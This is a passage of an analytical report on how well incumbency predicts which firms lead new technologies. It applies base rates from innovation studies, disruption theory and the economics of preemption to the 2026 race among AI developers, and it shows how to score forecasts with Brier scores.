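# How well incumbency predicts who leads a technology frontier

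## What counts as an incumbent, a leader and a good forecast

In the study of innovation, an incumbent is a firm that already makes and sells one generation of a product when a new technology arrives to replace it. Incumbents start with customers, cash, experienced staff and, in recent decades, a large store of data. Entrants, which are start-ups or companies from other industries, have to acquire most of these as they go. Economists and management scholars have argued for decades about how often this head start turns into leadership of the new technology. Forecasters who assume that the companies with the most data, money and talent will build the best AI are taking a side in that argument, often without realizing it.

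People can agree on the facts about AI and still disagree about whether incumbency helped, because they mean different things by "incumbent" and "lead". In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, program and work through long tasks on a computer. Google was among the richest companies in the world before anyone had built such a system. OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers, founded in 2015 and 2021, but both grew with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Other incumbents, including IBM, Apple and Amazon, have no model near the top.

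### Incumbents, entrants and backed entrants

*The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) defines an incumbent as a firm that manufactured and sold products of the generation just before the new one. It treats size as a separate variable, because firms that survive in a market tend to grow large, which makes the effects of incumbency and size easy to confuse. By this definition, a small typewriter maker was an incumbent when word processors arrived, and a giant oil company that started making them would have been an entrant.

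The definition of an incumbent has to be broadened somewhat to fit AI, because language models replace parts of many older products at once, such as search engines, translation software and voice assistants. A workable convention is to count any large technology company that existed before large language models, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, IBM or Baidu. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, began as a London start-up in 2010, but its work counts as Google's because Google bought it in 2014, before the transition. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is an entrant from another industry.

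Whether a firm is an incumbent depends on the date and the transition. In 2018 OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory that had just published its first GPT model and had nothing to sell. By 2023 it had ChatGPT, the best-known product in the field, and GPT-4, the strongest public model, and Google was trying to catch up. OpenAI entered the language-model transition as an entrant, and its later success doesn't change that. If something replaces language models, OpenAI will go into that transition as an incumbent with a product line to protect. Chandy and Tellis reprint a newspaper's account of the typewriter business in which the lead passed from Remington to Underwood, then to IBM, to Wang and, by 1996, to Microsoft, and no firm that led one stage pioneered the next.

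This matters for forecasting because forecasters can easily classify firms by their standing today and then conclude that established firms lead. A forecaster who cites OpenAI in 2026 as evidence for the power of incumbency makes this mistake. The term "current leader" avoids the confusion because it means whichever firm is in first place on the date of a forecast, whatever kind of firm it is.

OpenAI and Anthropic also belong in a separate class, backed entrants, which run their own research but depend on an incumbent's money or computers. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the computers that trained its models, and Amazon and Google have done much the same for Anthropic. This report credits the firm that directs the research, so a forecast naming Microsoft is a miss when OpenAI leads. One reasonable objection is that GPT-4 would probably not have existed in 2023 without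 Microsoft. Under this rule, incumbents get credit for one of the top three developers of 2026, but they would have a share in all three if credit went to whoever paid for the computers. Much of the disagreement over who won comes from this difference.

### First, best and biggest

"Leading" a technology can mean being first to sell it, having the best version of it, or selling the most. Among early jet airliners, the leader depends on which meaning is used. The British firm de Havilland was first, with the Comet, which began carrying paying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, and the type was out of passenger service for years. Boeing's 707, which entered service in 1958, outsold every other jet of its generation. The Convair 990, of which Convair built 37, was the fastest of that generation but could not fly as far as a 707, so which jet was best depended on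 the measure.

Douglas, whose propeller aircraft had dominated air travel since the 1930s, did not lead by any of these measures. But Douglas, Boeing, Convair and de Havilland had all sold propeller airliners, so all four were incumbents. By every measure, then, an incumbent led the move to jets, but the leading incumbent did not. Loose discussions of incumbency often confuse these two claims.

The first firm to sell a product has plenty of time to lose its lead before the product succeeds. Chandy and Tellis cite research by Golder and Tellis that found an average wait before sales took off of 17.7 years for products launched before the Second World War and 5.8 years for later ones. Chandy and Tellis's own study credits an innovation to the firm that first commercialised it. A base rate (how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases) from a count like that measures how often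 incumbents were first to market. It doesn't directly measure how often they had the best product five years later, and AI forecasts are mostly about the best product.

In this report, leadership in AI means performance. The frontier is the best result any developer has reached by a given date on a stated measure, and a frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or close to it. Commercial success is a separate matter. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* described constant leapfrogging among the model makers in 2025 and argued that success was coming to depend less on having the best model and more on timing.

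### The frontier in November 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the score, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers. The index moved a lot in the three weeks after the launch.

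| Developer | Kind of firm | Best score, 27 October | Best score, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed entrant | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Backed entrant | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | Incumbent | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon) |

Anthropic's November figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Google's from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's is calculated from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor's 57. In late October no other developer had a model above 50. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters the public can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, at 46, although Moonshot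 had not yet released the weights.

Forecasts can be scored on whether they predicted that Anthropic would hold first place, and on whether they predicted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be the frontier developers. The second test is more reliable, because first place changed hands so often during the year. When the previous version of the index came out in January, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* listed OpenAI at 50, Anthropic at 49 and Google at 48. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model was in tenth place, behind a new model from Meta, and that Google had still not released the flagship it had promised for June. By the week of 1–7 November, Google was first, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points, according to Souissi's (2026) survey for the French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique,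 *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*. By 18 November Google was third again, with a better model. Membership of the top three also changed, so a forecast that Google would be a frontier developer looked wrong in September and right in November.

Other measures would also reorder the table. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with the software that lets it edit and run code, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 against 58 for Claude Fable 5.2, which put Google level or slightly ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 1318 to 1271 in human graders' ratings of interactive 3D scenes the models built, and by 79 to 75 on a robotics test. Taking cost into account changes the order more. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per index task and Neon $6.44, and OpenAI's models offered the best score for the money at most price levels. Souissi compared the index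 with Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and found that OpenAI's models did better on standard tests than with human voters.

Which model leads also depends on how the index weights its nine tests. In late October, six models from five developers each came first on at least one test. Meta's Muse Wonder Full led on reading professional documents, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led on a set of terminal tasks. Changing the tests can also move the scores when the models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The index covers only models that Artificial Analysis was able to test, so it leaves out any stronger model that a company keeps in-house.

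### Scoring a forecast

Incumbency is a useful predictor only if a forecaster can apply it as a rule before the outcome is known and the rule does better than an uninformed guess. The list of incumbents should therefore be drawn up in advance, because in hindsight Google comes to mind more readily than IBM. The rule's success rate should also be compared with the share of candidates that were incumbents. If incumbents led in 60% of cases but also made up 60% of the candidates, they led no more often than they would have if leaders had been picked at random.

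The simplest uninformed forecast gives each candidate the same probability. A base rate from past transitions is better informed, if the past cases are comparable. In a fast-moving field, a third standard of comparison is the persistence forecast, which assumes that whoever leads now will still lead at the later date. Incumbency helps prediction only if it improves on these forecasts, however often incumbents win.

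Forecasters who give probabilities need a score that takes confidence into account. The usual one is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means being certain and wrong every time. Suppose someone was asked in early November 2026 who would be first on the Intelligence Index on 18 November, and answered as follows.

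| Candidate | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Google | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The imaginary forecaster's average is 0.127, better than the 0.222 that an even guess of one third each would have scored. A persistence forecast made with full confidence in the first week of November would have put 1 on Google and scored 0.667, far worse than the even guess.

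Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Before Gemini 4 came out, *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". If first place on the Intelligence Index counts as the state of the art, that forecast scores 1, the worst possible. SemiAnalysis might reply that it didn't mean a lead of a week or two, which is a good reason for a forecast to name its measure and date.

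Brier scores from different questions aren't directly comparable. With *n* candidates and one winner, an even guess scores (*n* − 1)/*n*², which is 0.222 for three candidates but 0.059 for sixteen. A score of 0.06 may therefore reflect excellent forecasting with three candidates, but it is about what an even guess scores with sixteen. The fair comparison is with a simple guess on the same question.

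Many forecasts of AI leadership name firms without giving probabilities. These can be scored on precision, the share of the named firms that turned out to lead, and recall, the share of the actual leaders that the forecaster had named. Either score is easy to inflate on its own. Naming only Google for November 2026 gives perfect precision but identifies just one of the three frontier developers. A forecast that names every developer in the world has perfect recall but is useless.

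As a trial, the rule "the incumbents will lead" can be applied to the sixteen developers in the comparison charts that Artificial Analysis published with Claude Fable 5.2's results. Seven were offshoots or divisions of large, older technology companies: Google, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent, Nvidia, Xiaomi and InclusionAI, which belongs to the Chinese payments company Ant Group. One of the seven was among the three leaders, so the rule was right about 14% of the firms it named and identified 33% of the leaders. Seven developers picked at random would on average have done better on both measures, at 19% and 44%.

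That result is fragile, though. With only three leaders, a second incumbent in the top group would have lifted the rule to 29% and 67%, well above chance. The result also depends on the list of candidates, which dates from November 2026, after the race. It omits Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, IBM and Baidu, several of which many people would have considered likely leaders in 2018. Adding those five lowers the incumbents' hit rate to one in twelve, against one in seven for a random draw.

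## How often incumbents led past technological transitions

A single race with three leaders is weak evidence about incumbency. Better evidence comes from the few researchers who collected many past transitions and counted how often the winner had sold the previous generation of the product. Some counted who sold a new technology first and others counted who ended up leading, and this difference accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

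### Who sold the new product first

Chandy and Tellis made the most careful count of first sellers. When they began, many managers and academics assumed that established firms miss the next generation of their own product, a belief they named the incumbent's curse. The evidence came mostly from studies of single industries, such as disk drives or the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chandy and Tellis wanted a sample that had not been chosen for its dramatic cases.

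Chandy and Tellis studied the 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994. They searched histories and old trade magazines for the most significant innovations in each category since 1850 and found 93. Over four years, one of the two researchers and nine assistants went through more than 250 books and 500 articles to establish who first sold each innovation, accepting a fact only if at least two published sources gave it. They found reliable information on 64. Three academics who had published on innovation rated each product on two nine-point scales, one for how far its core technology differed from the previous generation's and one for how much better it served customers. Chandy and Tellis classified the 53 products that averaged five or more on both scales as radical.

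They coded each first seller as an incumbent or an entrant by what it was selling when the new product went on sale. For the six innovations that met a need no earlier product had met, they treated the old service as the previous generation, such as human answering services for the telephone answering machine.

| Period | Radical innovations | First sold by an entrant | First sold by an incumbent |
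|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 30 | 73% | 27% |
| After the Second World War | 23 | 26% | 74% |
| Whole period | 53 | 53% | 47% |

Chandy and Tellis published the percentages, and the counts for the two periods are the whole numbers that fit them. The split over the whole period is close to even. The reversal at the war is striking, but the postwar sample is only 23. If incumbents and entrants had been equally likely to go first after the war, a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 6 would have occurred about 3% of the time.

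Chandy and Tellis also recorded how many people each firm employed at launch. Firms with fewer than 2,500 employees introduced 58% of the radical innovations overall. This split also reversed at World War II, with the smaller firms' share falling from 83% to 26%. Small and medium entrants introduced 42% of the innovations, large incumbents 30%, small and medium incumbents 17%, and large entrants, meaning big companies from other industries, 11%. Size seems to have helped firms that already knew the market more than it helped outsiders.

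These figures are shares of the winners. Big firms look much better when measured by the chance that a given firm wins. Companies with 2,500 or more employees never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers in the years with census figures, yet they introduced 42% of the innovations. Chandy and Tellis make the same argument for incumbents, which are a tiny fraction of all firms in an economy. But this comparison sets a low bar, because most firms never try to develop the product in question. A forecaster needs to know how incumbents did among the firms that tried, which the census figures don't show.

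The study counts first sellers, but some of them did not lead their markets ten years later, including MITS for the desktop computer (1975), Osborne for the portable computer (1981) and Amstrad for the palm computer (1993). Chandy and Tellis think this count understates the role of incumbents, because many established firms hold back a new product until an outsider launches one, then rush to release their own.

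The sample also covers only successful products in two classes of goods, which don't include engines, drugs or software. Chandy and Tellis found that incumbents rarely got their innovations by buying small firms, and that entrants rarely got theirs from large ones. Both practices are common in AI, and the three leading developers of 2026 are all of a kind that hardly appears in the sample.

### Which technologies went on to win

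Sood and Tellis (2011), in *Demystifying Disruption*, asked whether a new technology overtakes the old one and who is behind it when it does. They followed 36 technologies in seven markets, such as lighting and computer monitors. They included every technology in each market, whether or not it succeeded, which removes one large source of bias.

Their working paper, Sood and Tellis (2010), gives the definitions. A technology is a platform that rests on its own scientific principle, so incandescent, fluorescent and LED lamps are three technologies, and a better filament is only an improvement to one of them. A new technology makes a "lower attack" if, on arrival, it performs worse than the dominant technology on the measure that mainstream customers care about most. It makes an "upper attack" if it arrives performing better. Sood and Tellis then separate three events that people tend to lump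 together as disruption:

- Technology disruption happens when the new technology overtakes the dominant one on that main measure.
- Firm disruption happens when a firm using the new technology overtakes the market share of the largest firm using the best-selling older technology.
- Demand disruption happens when products based on the new technology outsell products based on the dominant one.

Sood and Tellis estimated the hazard of disruption, which is the chance that a disruption happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. They found that the hazard was lower when an entrant, rather than an incumbent, had introduced the technology, and when the technology had started out inferior. In these seven markets, an entrant with an inferior technology was the least threatening combination, although the newcomer with a crude, cheap product is the main threat in the popular story of disruption.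 Incumbents introduced inferior technologies as often as entrants did, and those technologies were no cheaper than the old ones. In the working paper, entrants with an initially inferior technology caused only 8% of technology disruptions and 25% of firm disruptions.

The other 75% includes entrants who arrived with a better product, so the 25% figure doesn't mean that incumbents won three times out of four. A higher hazard for incumbents' technologies doesn't mean that the market leader was safe either, because by these definitions one incumbent can disrupt another, as Boeing did to Douglas in jet airliners. The firm that introduces a technology may also not be the one to profit from it. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung later used them to become the market leader. In a later summary, Sood and Tellis (2014) say that in many cases the pioneer was not the one who succeeded.

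Leads in performance were often temporary, too. Gas-discharge lamps fell behind arc-discharge lamps after years without improvement, then regained the lead almost twenty years later. Incandescent lamps dominated sales for decades after better-performing lamps existed.

### Christensen's claim and the test of his cases

The best-known case against incumbents comes from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), in which the Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen popularized the term "disruption." His claim is narrower than the term's popular use. He distinguished "sustaining" innovations, which improve a product in ways its main customers already value, from "disruptive" ones. Disruptive innovations start out worse by those customers' standards but are smaller, cheaper or more convenient, so they appeal to people at the edge of the market. In disk drives, the industry he studied first,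 incumbents tended to lead the sustaining changes, but he wrote that in every case of disruptive technology the leaders were "entrants to the industry, not its incumbent leaders."

To use this, a forecaster must decide which kind of innovation is coming before anyone knows who will win. That is hard because, as *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) argues, no innovation is disruptive in itself. The internet was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to do what they already did, but a disruptive one for shops. *Disruptive Innovation* also accepts that some incumbents survive disruptive change, usually by setting up a separate unit with the freedom to pursue it.

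In 2014, the historian Jill Lepore checked Christensen's case studies for *The New Yorker* and, according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*, found them weak in several ways. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh published the fullest test in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They examined all 77 examples of disruption in Christensen's first book and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which he wrote with Michael Raynor.

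"How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?" breaks Clayton Christensen's theory into four elements and reports what 79 industry experts said about whether each case had them. To avoid leading the experts, the interviewers didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of the conversation. When two experts on the same case disagreed, the paper uses the answer that favored Christensen.

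| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements had outrun what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The most widely reported result was that seven cases, 9% of the total, met all four elements. That figure is low mostly because of one element, overshooting. The experts ruled it out in 60 cases, so no more than 17 could have met all four. One medical expert, asked whether surgery had overshot its patients' needs before keyhole methods arrived, wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death."

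The last element, whether incumbents floundered, matters more for a base rate. King and Baatartogtokh told the experts that floundering meant losing significant market share, and incumbents did so in 62% of the cases. In the other 38%, they coped, lived alongside the new firms or even gained from them. Incumbents often lost because they could not have competed, as with the sawmills that Christensen thought should have anticipated plastics. King and Baatartogtokh also found that some of Christensen's forecasts had failed. He and a co-author expected makers of 2.5-inch disk drives to lose out to makers of 1.8-inch drives, which no one produces any more. He and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but it remained a specialized tool.

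*MIT Sloan Management Review* later printed replies by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School, the lawyer Martin Bienenstock, and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements, that more than 40 articles had already tested or challenged it, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. Bienenstock called the 9% figure meaningless. He argued that Christensen never set out to explain every decline of a successful company and never denied that a superior product could beat an incumbent. On his reading, the theory is meant to identify which inferior products will take a leader's market. This is a reasonable defense, but in making it he gives up the broad claim that newcomers beat incumbents.

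Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, took a middle position in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. Because the theory is about well-run firms, he would use the first element only to select cases, discarding the 24 in which the incumbents weren't improving. He considered overshooting a side issue. He wanted to count how many of the remaining 53 cases met a stricter standard of failure than floundering. The published totals aren't detailed enough to determine that count. Even for floundering, they only narrow it to between 24 and 48 of the 53 cases (45% to 91%).

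Baatartogtokh answered Gans that Christensen and Raynor had handpicked the 77 cases, so the test had been "extraordinarily favorable to the theory." I think this is the strongest point in the exchange, and it also rules out using the 62% as a base rate. Christensen and Raynor chose these cases as examples of incumbents floundering, so I would expect incumbents to flounder less often in other transitions.

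A few forecasts made in advance offer a fairer test. In 2004, Christensen and two co-authors predicted whether newcomers would upset the leaders of six industries. Christensen and colleagues count four of the six predictions as correct. Without knowing the outcomes, Raynor used Christensen's theory to predict which of 48 ventures at the chipmaker Intel would survive, and did significantly better than chance. Students also improved at the same task after a short lesson in the theory. However, only about 10% of the ventures survived, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of market leadership.

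### Large firms since 2000

Chandy and Tellis's list of products stops in 1998, and the best later count across industries uses patents. Choi, Braguinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, call a patent novel if it is the first to combine two particular kinds of technology. One example is a Nike patent, filed in 2006, that combined wireless transmitters with shoes and clothing. They measured how many novel patents came from "mega firms," which NBER's *The Role of Mega Firms in Patenting and Follow-On Innovation* defines as the 50 listed American companies with the highest sales.

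Since 1980, the mega firms' share of novel patent applications has fallen and then risen steeply. ITIF's *Megafirms' Share of Novel Patent Applications Had Risen to 32-33 Percent* (2023) reports that, in the 2023 version of the study, the share was 22–23% in the early 1980s, 14% in 2000 and 32–33% by 2016. The level depends on whose patents are included in the total. The NBER summary, which counts all patenting entities, puts the share at about 8% in the early 2000s, but the share rises after that on either basis. Since 2001, the mega firms' novel patents have also led to more follow-on patents than other firms' have.

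This is decent evidence that large established companies have become more inventive, which fits Chandy and Tellis's finding for the decades after World War II. It is weaker evidence about who leads a transition, because a mega firm may not be an incumbent in the field where it files a patent, and 42% of novel patents have no follow-on patents in their first five years. Even in 2016, about two thirds of novel patents came from outside the mega firms.

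Studies of market position have similar findings. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) found that the risk of an industry's leading firms losing their places rose for several decades from 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. The same group's *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021) measured this risk as the chance that one of an industry's four largest firms by sales drops out of the top four within four years.

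In *How Incumbents Survive and Thrive*, Birkinshaw (2022) compared the Fortune 500, the list of America's largest companies by revenue, in 1995 and 2020. Only 17 of the 2020 companies were founded after 1995. Another 198 were on the 1995 list, 231 existed in 1995 but were too small to make it, and 54 were spin-offs or restructurings. Just 35 companies from the 1995 list had gone bankrupt. A similar count by *The Economist*, described by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), found 52 companies created since 1990.

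Survival is a much lower standard than leadership. IBM has survived every transition in computing since the 1950s but does not make a frontier model. The averages also include industries that changed little. In *The truth about disruption for big business*, London Business School's earlier version of his count, Birkinshaw found that new firms killed off old ones mostly in technology, retail and media, and that five sectors had no company founded since 1994. The technology sector's record is more relevant to a forecast about AI than the average is, and incumbents fared worse in that sector.

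### Eight transitions

All these counts treat incumbents or large firms as a group, but forecasters of AI usually name a particular company, often the one with the most money and staff. The table applies the same way of choosing to eight well-known transitions. For each, it lists the strongest firm in the existing business around the year the new technology became a commercial threat to it, and the leader about ten years later.

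| Transition | Strongest incumbent | Leader about ten years later | Was "the richest incumbent will lead" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film to digital cameras | Kodak, 1995 | Canon (incumbent), by worldwide sales | No |
| Feature phones to smartphones | Nokia, 2007 | Samsung (incumbent) by units, Apple (entrant) by profit and chip speed | No |
| Piston to jet aircraft engines | Curtiss-Wright and Pratt & Whitney, 1945 | Pratt & Whitney (incumbent), among American makers | Half |
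| Mainframes to personal computers | IBM, 1975 | IBM (incumbent), by sales | Yes |
| Early web search to Google | Yahoo, 1998 | Google (entrant), by searches | No |
| Combustion to electric cars | Toyota and Volkswagen, 2012 | Tesla (entrant), by battery-electric cars sold | No |
| Conventional to mRNA vaccines | Pfizer, 2010 | BioNTech (backed entrant) with Pfizer, by sales | Half |
| Expendable to reusable rockets | Boeing and Lockheed Martin, 2015 | SpaceX (entrant), by launches | No |

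The rule was right once, half right twice and wrong five times, which scores two out of eight if each half-right case counts as half. One of the incumbents led in four of the eight transitions, if smartphone leadership is measured by unit sales. The incumbent that wins often isn't the one a forecaster would have named, as with Boeing and Douglas.

Several of the verdicts depend on choices that a forecaster would have had to make in advance. IBM led personal computers in 1985, but Compaq passed it in 1994, so a twenty-year forecast would have failed. Kodak was the best-selling brand of digital camera in the United States around 2005, but not in the world. The table measures "richest" by the size of the business under threat, which selects Kodak and Nokia. By total sales, Canon was already larger than Kodak in 1995, because of its copiers and printers, and Samsung Electronics was larger than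 Nokia in 2007. A forecaster who compared whole companies might have chosen Canon and Samsung and been right both times, but would have chosen Curtiss-Wright over Pratt & Whitney in 1945 and been wrong.

The vaccine row raises the same problem of credit as OpenAI and Microsoft. BioNTech, a German company founded in 2008, designed the vaccine, and Pfizer ran most of the trials and sold it in most of the world. If credit goes to the firm that directed the research, the rule failed here too. SpaceX is hard to classify for a different reason. It had sold launches on expendable rockets for several years before it first landed a booster in December 2015, so Chandy and Tellis's coding would make it an incumbent, though few people in the industry would have called it one next to Boeing.

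The table's examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the pattern but don't prove it. With about ten plausible candidates in each transition, choosing at random would be right 10% of the time, and would get at least two of eight transitions right about 19% of the time. The selection is also biased toward upsets, because these are transitions most readers can name and people remember upsets. An equally accurate table could list General Electric and the fluorescent lamp, Philips and the compact disc, Seiko and the quartz watch, and the radio makers who moved into television, and it would make incumbents look very strong.

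### How famous failures distort the record

An OECD discussion of Germany's capacity to innovate cites Kodak, Nokia and Blockbuster as examples of past success not lasting, as do many business books. All three did fail, but they are a biased sample of incumbents. Chandy and Tellis observe that giants that fail attract more attention than giants that survive, and a writer who wants to explain why incumbents fail will naturally choose ones that did.

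The size of the distortion is easy to work out in principle. Suppose entrants overturn incumbents in a share *e* of all transitions. Writers record an upset with probability *u* and an incumbent's win with probability *w*. The share of upsets in the record is then

*eu* / (*eu* + (1 − *e*)*w*)

If an upset is five times as likely to become a case study as an incumbent's win, a true upset rate of 40% will look like 77%, and a true rate of 20% will look like 56%. Nobody knows the real ratio of *u* to *w*, so case studies alone can't recover *e*. The only remedy is to choose cases by a rule that ignores their outcomes, as Chandy and Tellis, and later Sood and Tellis, tried to do. Studies that do this often contradict received wisdom. A Census Bureau working paper, *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough*, used a statistical method to find breakthroughs across the whole American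 economy instead of relying on well-known ones. It found that the "shakeout," in which firms flood into a new industry and most soon disappear, is the exception, although textbook cases had made it seem normal.

People also remember winners such as Google and Tesla, but have mostly forgotten the search engines and electric-car start-ups that failed alongside them. King and Baatartogtokh think that in at least 30% of Christensen's cases the incumbents were simply outnumbered. When roadside restaurants and later the internet opened up, existing firms tried new ideas as readily as newcomers did, but there were far more newcomers, so the best idea usually came from one of them. Entrants as a group can therefore win most of the time even though each one has a poor chance. Outnumbered incumbents can still win, as in bionic limbs, where they pioneered and came to dominate the new industry even though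 most of the firms investing in it were entrants.

After these corrections, I'd put the chance that some incumbent leads a transition chosen without regard to its outcome at between a half and three quarters. The lower figure is roughly Chandy and Tellis's result for the whole period, and the upper is roughly their result since the war. Sood and Tellis's hazards and the patent counts support the upper part of the range, and the turnover in the technology sector supports the lower part. For the single richest incumbent, the only figure here is the table's two in eight, which is little better than a guess.

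Predicting which firm will lead requires dividing the incumbents' combined chance among them. The November 2026 list of sixteen AI developers had seven incumbents and nine entrants. If incumbents as a group have a 50% chance of holding first place, an even split within each group gives each incumbent about 7% and each entrant about 6%, so knowing which firms are incumbents barely helps predict the leader. If incumbents have a 75% chance, each incumbent gets about 11% and each entrant about 3%.

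## Why incumbents lead some transitions and lose others

Radio makers went on to lead television, while Yahoo lost web search to Google. A forecaster who knew in advance which kind of transition was coming could do much better than one using a base rate, which treats all transitions alike. Economists have mostly looked for the difference in incentives, meaning how much an incumbent stands to gain by moving first. Without that incentive, a firm doesn't try, or tries late. Management scholars have mostly looked at capabilities, meaning whether what a firm knows and owns still helps it, because a firm that lacks the capability tries and fails.

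### What a firm gains by moving first

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from a new technology than an outsider does, because some of the profit from the new product only replaces profit from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that a monopolist also has more to lose if someone else develops the technology first, which gives it a reason to innovate before a newcomer does.

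Both arguments can apply to the same firm. Suppose an incumbent sells the only product in a market, and whoever develops a better one first will have exclusive rights to it. The table gives hypothetical yearly profits in millions of dollars, before subtracting research costs.

| What happens | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent launches it first | 130 | 0 |
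| The entrant launches it first | 40 | 50 |

If the incumbent is sure that no entrant will develop the new product, developing it would raise the incumbent's earnings from 100 to 130, a gain of 30. An entrant starts from nothing and would gain 50. The replacement effect therefore dominates, and the entrant would pay more for the research even though the incumbent would earn far more with the new product.

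Now suppose the incumbent is sure that an entrant will launch if it doesn't. Waiting would leave it with 40 instead of 100, so launching first is worth 90, and it will outspend an entrant for whom launching is still worth 50. The product and the profits are the same as before, and only the incumbent's expectation of what happens if it waits has changed.

Preemption succeeds in this case because one firm selling everything earns 130, while two competing firms would earn only 90 between them. The incumbent will pay more than an entrant to be first because it wants to keep the 40 that competition would destroy. It loses that advantage when the new product is so good that nobody wants the old one, which Arrow called a drastic innovation. An entrant would then earn the full 130 and the incumbent nothing, so each would pay up to 130 to be first.

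Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most wins for certain. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied with a model in which nobody can be certain of winning. She concluded that the incumbent invests less than the challenger, and so gets the patent less than half the time. The invented figures show roughly why. Let *r* be the chance that an entrant succeeds if the incumbent waits. The incumbent's expected profit from waiting is 100(1 − *r*) + 40*r*, so launching first is worth

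130 − (100 − 60*r*) = 30 + 60*r*

This is more than the entrant's 50 only if *r* is above one third. For a drastic innovation, the incumbent's gain is 30 + 100*r*, which is below the entrant's 130 unless the incumbent is certain that a rival will succeed. In Reinganum's model, both firms also choose how much to invest, but the mechanism is similar. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it loses less from delay than the entrant does.

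*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's 2006 survey of this research, lists the conditions his preemption result with Newbery depends on. The highest spender must be almost certain to win the patent, and the patent must keep everyone else out. Entrants must have no other way into the market, and an entrant that wins the patent must be unable to make a deal with the incumbent over the rights. The incumbent must also have no competitors in the old product. AI developers meet almost none of these conditions. Preemption is weaker still when there are many incumbents, because each would have to pay the full cost of keeping an entrant out while sharing the benefit with the others.

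Uncertainty doesn't always favor the entrant, though. If the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, Gilbert found plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. He also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the firm with the most accumulated research cuts its research spending and relies on what it has already learned, while the firm behind it spends more to catch up.

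So judging by incentives alone, incumbents will probably move early when the new product is a moderate improvement and a rival is visibly close. They will tend to hang back when the product would make their own obsolete and few people believe in it yet.

### Disk drives with one motive removed at a time

The profits real firms would have made if events had gone differently are much harder to work out than those of invented firms. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) estimated them for makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, the industry where Christensen found his first examples. He concluded that cannibalization, meaning sales that a firm's new product takes from its old one, explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. The method is easiest to follow in an earlier draft with the same title (Igami, 2013), where the headline figure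 was 51%.

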